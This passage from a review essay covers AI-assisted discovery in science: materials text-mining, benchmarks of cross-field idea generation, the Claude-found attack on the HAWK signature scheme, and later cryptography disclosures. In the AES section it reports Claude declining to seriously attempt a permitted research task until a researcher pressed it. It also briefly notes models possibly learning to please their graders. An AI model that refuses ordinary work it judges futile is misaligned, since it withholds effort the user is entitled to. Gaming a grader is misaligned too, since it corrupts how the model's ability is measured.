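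Sourati and Evans found that the more a property's specialists overlapped with the people who worked on a material, the sooner someone connected the material to the property. A program that predicts near-term discoveries well will therefore tend to pick compounds that specialists are about to reach anyway, though it may save them a few years. A program meant to supplement human researchers should instead look for good ideas that nobody is in a position to have. It will score worse on a time-sliced test as it gets better at finding them.

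To find such ideas, Sourati and Evans scored each candidate on its plausibility, measured by the closeness of the word vectors, and its remoteness from people, measured by the number of steps between the property and the material through shared authors. A setting called β, which runs from −1 to 1, controls how the two scores combine. Negative values favour candidates that scientists are likely to think of. At zero, only plausibility matters, as in the 2019 study. Positive values favour plausible candidates that are far from any scientist who might suggest them, which Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses.

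As β increased, fewer of the predictions appeared in later papers, and for most properties, the ones that did appear took longer. For Covid-19, none of the predictions with β above 0.4 appeared during the study period. *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (Sourati and Evans, 2022) had reported the same pattern. A random list would also contain ideas that nobody will study, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the neglected ideas are any good.

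Sourati and Evans couldn't check that against later papers, so they used theoretical scores. They scored thermoelectric candidates by their calculated power factor, ferroelectric ones by their estimated polarisation, and drugs by how close their targets were to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. As β rose past zero, the chance that scientists would reach a candidate fell quickly, but the average theoretical score didn't fall much until β reached about 0.4. The best compromise was usually a β between 0.2 and 0.3. In that range, scientists were very unlikely to reach the candidates, which for some properties had higher theoretical scores than scientists' published discoveries.

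This is the paper's most interesting result, but it has the weakest evidence because nobody made the alien materials. Sourati and Evans regard the theoretical scores as conservative, since they come from accepted science that specialists could already consult, but accepted calculations can still be inaccurate. Tshitoyan and colleagues found a correlation of only 31% between rankings by calculated power factor and rankings by laboratory measurement. Rankings from their word vectors had a 59% correlation with measurements for 83 materials, although the abstracts may already have discussed how well some of those materials performed.

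Specialists may also have good reasons to avoid a compound. It may be toxic, expensive, unstable or impossible to make, and a power factor doesn't measure any of these problems. A program with no data on mercury's toxicity would probably identify HgZnTe as a neglected opportunity. Without laboratory tests, it is hard to tell how many alien hypotheses researchers have overlooked and how many they have considered and sensibly dropped.

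### A concept graph from 221,000 abstracts

Both earlier studies linked materials to properties. *Predicting new research directions in materials science using large language models* (Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to almost any technical idea, such as "selective laser melting" or "molecular architecture". The team, based mainly at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, trained the language model Llama 2 on 200 labelled abstracts and then used it to extract concepts from about 221,000 more. The model could identify a concept even when the exact phrase was missing. For example, it converted "short carbon fibre reinforced" composites to "carbon fibre reinforcement".

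The team turned these lists into a graph of about 137,000 concepts, linking any two that appeared in the same abstract. A separate neural network, much smaller than the language model, then predicted which unlinked concepts would appear together next. Some versions used only the pattern of links, some used vectors representing what the concepts mean, and the best ones used both.

The test used two million pairs of concepts that had no link before 2020. Only 307 of them, or 0.015%, gained one by the end of 2022. The best version had an AUC of 0.943, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen pair that gained a link above a randomly chosen pair that did not about 94% of the time. New links are so rare, however, that most of the pairs a program flags will still be wrong. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs would produce about 20,000 false alarms, against at most 307 correct predictions.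 Marwitz and colleagues accept this because they would rather have experts sift through bad suggestions than miss a good one.

The results depend heavily on how far apart the concepts already were. Nearly all the pairs had one or two other concepts between them.

| | One concept between | Two concepts between |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs tested | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Pairs that gained a link | 290 | 17 |
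| Best AUC | 0.916 | 0.839 |
| New links found using the pattern of links | 73.1% | 5.9% |
| New links found using the concepts' meanings | 70.0% | 35.3% |

About one in 3,000 of the closer pairs gained a link, compared with one in 66,000 of the more distant ones. The overall AUC is higher than the AUC for either distance because it also counts ranking close pairs above distant ones, which requires little insight. Using meaning clearly helped with the distant pairs, but the increase from 5.9% to 35.3% came from finding six links instead of one.

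Even the distant pairs may not be very far apart. Common concepts such as "mechanical property" and "X-ray diffraction" link to most of the graph, so two ideas can be a few steps apart without having much in common. All the abstracts came from materials science, and the program did not pick up core concepts from biology. The field is large and varied, but the graph could not have suggested anything like applying number theory to plane geometry.

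#### What the experts thought

Marwitz and colleagues also gave ten materials scientists personal lists of suggestions based on their recent papers, and discussed them in half-hour interviews. Of 292 suggestions, the scientists called 77 (26%) interesting. They already knew 71, found 36 trivial, dismissed 99 as nonsense and were unsure about nine.

About half of the suggestions were already known or trivial when the program combined two of a scientist's own topics. When it combined one of the scientist's topics with any concept in the graph, 45% were nonsense. Filtering out very general concepts, and pairs that were too similar or too unrelated, raised the share of interesting suggestions in the second group from 18% to 30%.

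Language models then picked 53 of the suggestions and wrote a short explanation of how each might work. The scientists found 24 of the 53 interesting, a much better rate than for the full lists. Several changed their minds about an idea they had called nonsense after reading the explanation. The explanations may have revealed real merit or just made weak ideas sound better. Five of the nine suggestions that paired concepts with two others between them also counted as interesting, which is encouraging, but nine is a very small sample.

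The study did not include random pairings or ideas from colleagues for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 26% is a good rate. Marwitz and colleagues describe the interviews as anecdotal. Pascal Friederich, who led the work, told Dumé (2026), in *AI could help human scientists pick promising research topics*, that the method is not an "invention machine". A few good ideas may well be worth half an hour of a scientist's reading, but turning an interesting idea into a working material would still take much more work.

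### Materials made in the laboratory

The evidence from these three studies is mostly about papers, not working materials. The 2019 study reports no new compound from the laboratory, and Sourati and Evans relied on calculations. Marwitz and colleagues discuss five of their program's suggestions in detail and give new laboratory data for one, pairing "conventional ceramic" with "graphene oxide". They grew a shell of iron oxide on graphene and report that the material stored charge well in lithium-ion cells. The data are preliminary and unpublished, and other researchers had already mixed oxides with graphene, though by a different method.

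Text mining has led to working materials when the task was narrower. *Materials Informatics* (2026), a review, describes a group that extracted compositions and measured properties from 14,425 articles on superalloys, the metals used where parts must stay strong at high temperatures. From this data, the group predicted three new cobalt alloys whose strengthening particles would survive above 1,250°C. When they made the alloys, the predictions were off by an average of 0.81%. This is stronger evidence than any of the time-sliced tests, but the program filled gaps in one field's data, and a superalloy specialist with enough time could have compiled the same table. An older review, *Recent Advances and Applications of Deep Learning Methods in Materials Science* (2021), describes a similar success in which a combination of five dyes performed about as well as an existing standard.

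Research agents have produced more materials since 2025, mostly by searching within a type of material that people had chosen. MIT's *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* describes CRESt, which combines published results with robotic experiments. CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries in 3,500 tests and found a catalyst that gave record power in one kind of fuel cell. Tohoku University's *Large Language Model Guides Discovery of Catalysts for Clean Energy Tech* (2026) reports that the model ChatHEA helped choose the elements for another fuel cell catalyst and plan the experiments. In *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2025), agents generated hundreds of thousands of structures for porous crystals made of metals and organic molecules, and researchers synthesized five of them.

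Other agents have shown that they can run a laboratory, which is a different skill from having ideas. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), agents grew and analysed 18 thin films without human help and found the best temperature range, but the material was LiCoO₂, a well-known battery cathode material. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) lists several more such systems, including one that made the insect repellent DEET. Google has connected its Co-Scientist to a reactor that grows materials from vapour. According to a summary of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), the system designed a safe way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered compounds. The reactor produced a layered material that resembles an MXene, but the team has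 not confirmed its atomic structure.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Extracts Structure-Function Relationships from Plants for New Materials* (Luu et al., 2025) is the clearest attempt to connect separate fields. The team gave a language model papers on plants that change shape with humidity and asked it for ideas in materials engineering. One of these papers described a paper-like sheet made from pollen, which curls as the air gets damper. When asked what coating might stop the curling, the model suggested paraffin wax, and the team found that it worked. Petroleum jelly had worked in an earlier study, so this was a small step, and Luu et al. say the prediction was not very unconventional.

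The team also used the model's designs and procedures to make a new adhesive from pollen, and measured its strength. People had already linked plant science and engineering when the team chose the two subjects, and the model generated ways to use that link. The team chose these plants partly because it had close access to the experiments on them.

Making the materials is the slowest part of this work. *The Rise of Generative AI for Metal-Organic Framework Design and Synthesis* (2025) notes that researchers still do most of the laboratory checks by hand and can make only a few of the candidates that AI systems generate. Many candidates may be impossible to make. The company Discovered Materials runs a test called *Material Discovery Bench*, which asks models to find new insulators that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips. All seven models found new materials by calculation,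 and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. Only one of the materials, also from GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a plausible way to make it. The company is now trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory.

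## Measuring whether models are especially good at this

The unit distance result shows that a model can find a useful cross-domain connection, but not that models are especially good at finding them. A model that gets better at mathematics in general will solve more problems of every kind, including some that need two subjects. The stronger claim is that models do better at connecting fields than their general ability predicts.

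### Why the comparison needs four scores

Suppose researchers wrote two sets of problems, one that needs knowledge from a single field and one that needs a connection between two fields. They then gave both sets to models and to specialists, with these invented results:

| | Inside one field | Across fields |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 40% | 35% |
| Specialists | 50% | 15% |

The models beat the specialists by 20 points across fields but lose to them by 10 points inside one field. The models' special advantage at connecting fields is the difference between those results, 30 points. If the models had scored 70% inside one field, they would have led by 20 points on both sets. They would then be better researchers overall but have no special advantage at connecting fields, even with the same cross-field score.

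Leaving out any of the four scores makes the result ambiguous. Without the specialists' scores, for example, the table would show only that the models' score fell by five points, which could mean either that models are good at crossing fields or that the cross-field problems were easy. The specialists' fall from 50% to 15% shows that the problems were not easy for people.

The choice of specialists also matters. On a problem that needs class field theory, a geometer working alone is a weak comparison for a model. Two specialists who know both subjects between them would be a stronger one, and the models' advantage might disappear against such pairs. The advantage would still be useful in practice, since the right two people often never meet, but it would reflect how people organise research rather than the limits of what they can do.

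If specialists score 90% on problems within one field, no model can lead them by more than 10 points there. A larger lead on harder cross-field problems would then look like a special talent for connecting fields, even if the model had none. The problem sets also need to be fairly large. With 100 problems in each, the 30-point advantage in the table would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

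Nobody seems to have published all four scores, although several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 supply some of them.

### What the benchmarks test

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) present the test closest to Swanson's kind of reasoning in *GIANTS*. They collected about 17,000 examples from eight subjects, including mathematics, physics, economics and biology. For each example, a language model read a published paper, picked two earlier papers whose ideas the paper had combined, and wrote down the resulting insight. The system being tested sees only summaries of the two earlier papers and has to predict that insight. Another language model rates how similar the prediction is to the real insight, from 1 to 10.

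Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.43, slightly below the 4.75 of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller open model. The team then trained Qwen3-4B by rewarding it for predictions closer to the real insights, which raised its average to 5.97, the best result. On the judge's scale, a 5 or 6 means the prediction overlaps with the insight but misses at least one core mechanism. The training used only papers on language processing, yet the score rose in every subject. The model may have learned something general about how papers build on each other, or it may have learned how such insights are usually worded.

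The system is given the two papers, whereas Swanson had to find them. Finding them is a large part of the work, since fish oil came 1,025th in one ranking of possible partners for Raynaud's. He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately left out the search to study the other part of the work. They also break down the scores by the subject of the later paper, not by how far apart the two earlier papers are, and no specialists attempted the task. Preprints usually carry subject labels, so somebody could probably sort the existing examples into same-field and cross-field pairs and get the models' scores on each with little extra work.

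*BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 177 diabetes-related links that first appeared in 2024. The agent received the two linked terms, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, and could search a database of older research. It then had to choose the relationship between them from a list of twelve, including "cause", "treat" and "prevent".

The best agent chose correctly 38.4% of the time. The same model did better, at 43.4%, when the team gave it relevant articles and asked for an answer. With no articles, it scored 36.7%. These results are weak because the benchmark's rules allow only three of the twelve relationships between a chemical and a disease, so anyone who knew the rules could get a third of the chemical-disease questions right by guessing. Adding a separate critic lowered accuracy, to 17.5% when the critic was at its strictest. All these tests used GPT-4o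 mini, a small model that was already old in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

In *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026), a model reads a description of a new technology and ranks 100 earlier contributions by how likely the technology is to have depended on them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the real prerequisites are near the top. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.48 on papers published after its training data ended, compared with 0.12 for a random order. Unlike GIANTS, this tests whether a model can choose the relevant earlier work. However, the description comes from the paper that used that work, so it may give away some of the prerequisites.

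In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) do compare models with people. They had six models search the literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computing. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026. For ideas, the models' average score was 18% of the human level, which the team set by comparing the human papers with one another. The human level was itself only about 12%, because papers in the same area seldom share an approach or a research plan.

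In *IdeaTaste*, the models often identified the problems researchers were working on but seldom proposed the same concrete approach. The comparison is a little unfair because researchers writing in mid-2026 had read papers from earlier that year and talked to colleagues, while the models had only the older literature.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also compared models with people, on designing experiments in AI research. Both it and *IdeaTaste* score models and people within one broad field. *GIANTS* and *BioVerge* have no human scores, and both mix closely related pairs with more distant ones. None of these studies measures how well specialists connect separate fields. One likely reason is cost, since the average expert attempt in *TasteVal* cost $9,123, including pay and computing. At that price, 200 attempts would cost about $1.8 million.

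### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its answers were in the model's training data. The link between fish oil and Raynaud's is useless as a test for this reason. Textbooks and reviews have repeated it for decades, and the *GIANTS* and *BioVerge* papers both retell it, so a model that proposes fish oil today may just be repeating Swanson's published finding.

Jansen estimated the effect of contamination by comparing each model's scores on papers from before and after its training data ended. Language models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 higher on the older papers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.53 on older papers and 0.48 on newer ones. The difference is modest, and some of it may be because the older problems were easier. But this was a ranking task, and contamination could matter much more where the answer is a single memorable fact.

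*GIANTS* uses training examples from before July 2023 and tests on later papers. The models may still have seen some of the test papers, because they had already learned from huge collections of text, some of it probably more recent. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because both the original Qwen3-4B and the version the team trained had learned from the same collections, and only the trained version scored well. If Gemini 3 Pro had seen any of the test papers, that did not help it much either.

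*IdeaTaste* provides a cleaner test because two of its six models came out before 2026 and could not have been trained on any of the papers used for comparison. Those two matched more human ideas than the newer models did.

Contamination may not cancel out in a four-score comparison. Science writers like stories in which one field solves another's problem, so a successful cross-field discovery is probably retold more often than an equally difficult result inside one field. A model that had memorised more of the cross-field answers would then seem especially good at finding them. The safest remedy is a prospective test, in which the model makes a prediction before anyone knows the answer and an experiment or proof later shows whether it was right.

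### Tests that reward predictable work

Removing contamination with a time-sliced test brings back the weakness seen in materials science, where such tests penalised neglected connections.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI ideas that appeared in no human paper were neglected opportunities. Experts reviewed AI proposals and real 2026 papers without knowing which were which, and they gave the lowest ratings to the proposals with these unmatched ideas. The team concludes that the ideas were mostly weaker rather than overlooked.

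This is useful evidence against assuming that an unusual idea from a model is a good one that others have missed. But the experts judged the ideas without anyone testing them, and specialists in 1985 might have given a low rating to fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. An average also doesn't show whether there are a few excellent ideas among many poor ones, and a few would be enough to make a search worthwhile.

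With one method, Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, covered 5.95% of the human ideas in machine learning systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released more than a year later, covered 2.32%. It would be surprising if Llama 4 Scout were the better researcher. One possible explanation is that vaguer proposals match more papers, so a model can raise its score by being general as well as by being right.

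### Fluent ideas and missing failures

Language models do much of the grading in these benchmarks because experts are expensive. In *GIANTS*, the grading model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average ratings of two doctoral students, which is fairly good. But that check covered only 60 predictions, and both students were computer scientists, while the benchmark also covers physics and economics.

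The winning model was also trained on scores from a Gemini judge, so it may have learned to produce answers that similar judges score highly. He-Yueya and colleagues guarded against this by doing the final grading with a different Gemini model, then repeating it with a judge from another company. The trained model still came first, but its lead was smaller.

Good writing can mislead human judges. In the expert reviews for *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals came closest to the real papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who gives credit for polish will therefore overrate them. The risk is probably greatest for ideas that connect separate fields, because few reviewers know both fields well enough to notice when a well-written argument is wrong.

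Model judges also have trouble assessing the substance of ideas. Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which models disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces a benchmark, released by the research institute Ai2, that tests how well models judge novelty, along with a way to build new test sets.

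Publishing successes without failures creates a different bias, which was Wood's complaint about the unit distance result. Benchmarks avoid this when their makers report every attempt, but their test sets can have a similar bias. *GIANTS* includes only papers with at least two citations, and *BioVerge* takes its links from the 50 highest-ranked journals among its candidates. Every pair in both tests has a connection to find, so neither can measure how often a model would claim a connection between unrelated things.

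### Why most flagged connections are wrong

That error rate matters because very few pairs of facts have a useful connection. The base rate is the share of candidate connections that are true and useful. Suppose a method searches 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are true. It catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990.

| | True links | False links |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 9,990 |
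| Flagged by the method | 8 | about 100 |

The method catches 80% of the true links and rejects 99% of the false ones, but only eight of its roughly 108 flags are true, or about 7%. Catching all ten true links would raise this share to just 9%, while flagging 0.1% of the false links instead of 1% would raise it to 44%. A system that searches widely therefore gains much more from rejecting bad ideas than from finding the last few good ones.

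The base rate in this example may be high, since it is nearly seven times the share of pairs that gained a link in the 2026 concept graph.

Whether the false flags matter depends on how hard they are to check. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that mathematicians establish a claim by proof and empirical scientists by experiment. If each of the 108 flags comes with a complete formal proof, a computer can check them all, throw out the 100 bad ones and leave eight correct results. The false flags then use some computing time but don't damage anyone's career.

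In medicine, testing a false flag can cost as much as testing a true one. The fish oil trial had 32 patients, so testing 108 flags in trials of that size would require about 3,500 patients. Laboratory screening could eliminate many candidates first, but it also costs money and can reject a good treatment.

Experiments can also give wrong results, unlike correctly checked proofs. If each trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, about six of the eight true links would pass, along with five of the 100 false ones. Almost half of the "confirmed" connections would be wrong, and researchers would have to repeat the trials to find out which.

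In mathematics, a connection is easy to check only after somebody has turned it into a proof. A computer can't verify a suggestion such as "try number fields of growing degree". Somebody has to work out the details, and if they fail, the suggestion may still be good. OpenAI's model failed in about half of its later runs on the unit distance problem, even though the connection existed. Repeated attempts are at least practical when each one needs only computing.

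### Choosing ideas before testing them

When tests are slow, someone has to choose which ideas to test. Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well models make such choices in AI safety research in *TASTE* (August 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them. The team selected 92 pairs in which one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in the ratings.

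Other researchers' ratings agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score up to ten points above or below 50%, so Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than guessing. At low reasoning effort, Fable 5 scored 48%. It was the only model that did better with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

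Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

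The human figure of 77% also needs some caution, because it describes fairly clear cases and people may do much worse on close ones. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement reached 68% only when the team counted judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence, and it rose further when they chose pairs with large differences in score. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the models couldn't discuss their answers with anyone. The person who replied accepted this but argued that giving models more time to reason is a better way to vary their effort. The researchers also had little time, about six minutes per proposal in the first round.

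The earlier example, with eight true flags and 100 false ones, gives a rough idea of how much judgement of this quality would help. A judge that accepts 60% of the true flags and rejects 60% of the false ones would keep about five true flags and 40 false ones, raising the share of true flags from 7% to 11%. If both rates were 77%, the share would rise to 21%. Either judge would save a lot of experiments but would also discard some of the few good ideas.

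Ratings on paper can also be a poor guide to results, since an idea can seem novel and exciting partly because nobody has yet found its flaws. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Chenglei Si and colleagues, 2025) compared ideas from models and people before and after researchers carried them out. Experts initially preferred the models' ideas, but according to Zhong and colleagues' summary, that advantage narrowed once the ideas were put into practice.

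Models seem to be better at designing a study than at choosing its subject. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict *IdeaTaste*, where the models did best at matching the problems people were working on, because picking a popular question is easier than picking an important one that others have missed.

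*TasteVal* provides the strongest evidence in the models' favour because it scores ideas by the results of trying them. Its eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code and runs the experiments. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. To reach the same results, the experts needed on average 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

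Solutions to these tasks can also be scored quickly, usually in less than ten minutes, unlike most scientific work. In a variation on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and did not say how they would calculate them. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not faced this harder version, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, but a drop is what one would expect if much of the models' skill lies in trying things and keeping what works.

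Jaffe and Sherburn report that the models' strongest solutions did not "perform non-obvious cross-domain adaptation". They also had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Many combined existing techniques, some altered one, and none contained a component new to the literature. But the human experts' solutions contained no new components either, and 72% of them combined existing techniques. Combining familiar methods may have been the best strategy for tasks with a clear score and 40 hours of computing, so the absence of distant connections could reflect the tasks as much as the models.

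## A cryptographic weakness found with AI

In cryptography, a mathematical result can itself be an attack, because most systems depend on some problem being too hard to solve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes the best-documented example involving AI. Working with one researcher, the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures.

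### What halving key strength means

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The signer keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An attacker who works out the private key can forge the signer's signature on anything, including a fake software update.

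A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use today. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for more schemes that could resist such a computer, and HAWK was among the entries. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and disguises it. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices have the same shape.

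Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. Breaking a scheme with 128-bit strength should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. If its strength falls to 64 bits, an attacker needs only about 2⁶⁴ steps, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Anthropic says the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, meaning that keys would have to be twice as large to restore the original security. The estimated number of steps fell enormously, but the exponents fell by slightly less than half. The figures for the two larger versions come from NIST's public forum, as reported by the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), part of a company that sells cryptographic assessments.

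| Version | Steps before | Steps after | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 10³² times |

Only HAWK-256 can now feasibly be broken on a real computer, and it was a practice target that nobody had proposed using. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code should recover one of its keys in under four hours on a large server. The larger versions are still far too hard to break. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) calls the scheme broken, but Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says people could still use it securely, though it would be too inefficient to compete.

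### What the researcher and the model each did

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Several copies of Claude reviewed the literature and ran experiments. Two of them investigated the idea that led to the attack. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked.

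This suggests considerable uplift, since few people could learn a new branch of cryptography and produce a leading result in 60 hours. But Anthropic did not test how far the same researcher would have got with other tools. The price would also deter many criminals, though not a government.

A second result shows that models do not always show the patience and doubt that helped with the unit distance problem. Another Anthropic researcher asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. At first Claude would not seriously try, on the grounds that so many people had already studied AES. The researcher told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible and later sent several messages urging it to look for something difficult and new.

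After three days, Claude found an idea that led to an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack applies to a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling and is still far from practical. Claude had the relevant knowledge from the start, but the belief that the search was worthwhile had to come from a person.

### Depth within one literature

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK was one of nine schemes to go forward. But a participant in the forum discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST as saying that a main challenge for HAWK would be to understand its "relatively novel security assumptions" more fully. HAWK's two years of review on a new problem are weaker evidence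 of security than AES's 25 years on an old one.

According to Anthropic, earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. They had not established whether such a symmetry could be found, and Claude found one. In Swanson's cases both premises were already published, but here Claude had to discover one of them.

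Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked with Ludo Pulles towards an attack, believes only "one modest step" was missing. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction. Van Gent has some reason to emphasise how much people had already done, but Anthropic, which would benefit from making the step look larger, also credits the earlier proof.

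The symmetry comes from algebraic number theory, as Straznickas and Weis explain in Anthropic's technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026). That subject was far from the field most specialists in the unit distance problem knew. HAWK, however, builds its keys from a number field, so cryptographers could hardly study the scheme without algebraic number theory.

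Other people were also close to finding the attack. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team describes a separate, weaker attack that a researcher produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated 17 July. Leiden University reports that a person reached results similar to Claude's later in the same week, although news of Claude's success may have helped. Specialists would have been less likely to get this close if the answer had depended on a field they did not read.

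The evidence therefore suggests that the HAWK finding came from deep knowledge of one literature rather than from connecting separate fields. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic published Claude's working for the AES attack but not for HAWK. One of the agents may have taken an idea from an unexpected source, though neither Ducas nor Van Gent mentions this. If the finding did stay within one field, it shows that a model can discover a security weakness without being especially good at connecting distant subjects.

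### Why HAWK was easy to deal with

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and consulted the US government before publishing. The result appeared on NIST's mailing list on 28 July, and an outside cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours. The designers, who had known about the attack for weeks, withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement.

They concluded that any repair would make the scheme uncompetitive. HAWK's main attraction was its compact signatures, but Qtonic Quantum Research Team notes that the public key and signature in its largest version were already about as big combined as those of an existing standard.

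Anyone could check the attack by choosing a key and seeing whether Anthropic's code recovered it. But two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, because that attack is far too slow to run. Participants in the NIST forum worried that AI would soon produce more claims than people could assess, and some wanted each claim to come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target.

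Publishing the details was also fairly safe because nobody relied on HAWK to protect anything. Its designers could remove the danger by withdrawing HAWK, which nobody can do with a weakness in the human body. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a flaw with immediate effects on real systems would raise harder questions, and asked universities, governments and industry to help answer them.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December

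Some of those questions became urgent within five months. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government systems and breaks codes, urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In its notice, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA attributed part of the urgency to AI companies' discoveries about systems already in use.

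Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more details in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error would not remove them. Users have to move to systems based on different mathematics, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Moving cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

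The two companies reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. This secrecy makes sense for systems in use, but it means outsiders cannot run the attack and judge the danger for themselves, as they could with HAWK.

Attackers can learn something even from a warning without details. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice which common systems were probably weakest and that the attack probably does not need a quantum computer. Valsorda may be wrong, but the example shows why it is hard to warn people safely. Defenders need to know which systems to replace, and the same information gives attackers a hint in Gowers's sense, by narrowing their search.

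### Whether to pause the research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

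The joint statement neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing the reports. The terms of the request and what the companies did in response are therefore still uncertain.

VandeHei gives the fullest account of the government's reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security. On this view, a pause has a clear benefit, because China cannot steal an attack that the companies have not developed.

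Anthropic and OpenAI say they continue to test their models mainly to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and to find weaknesses early so that defenders have time to act. They also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing AI research.

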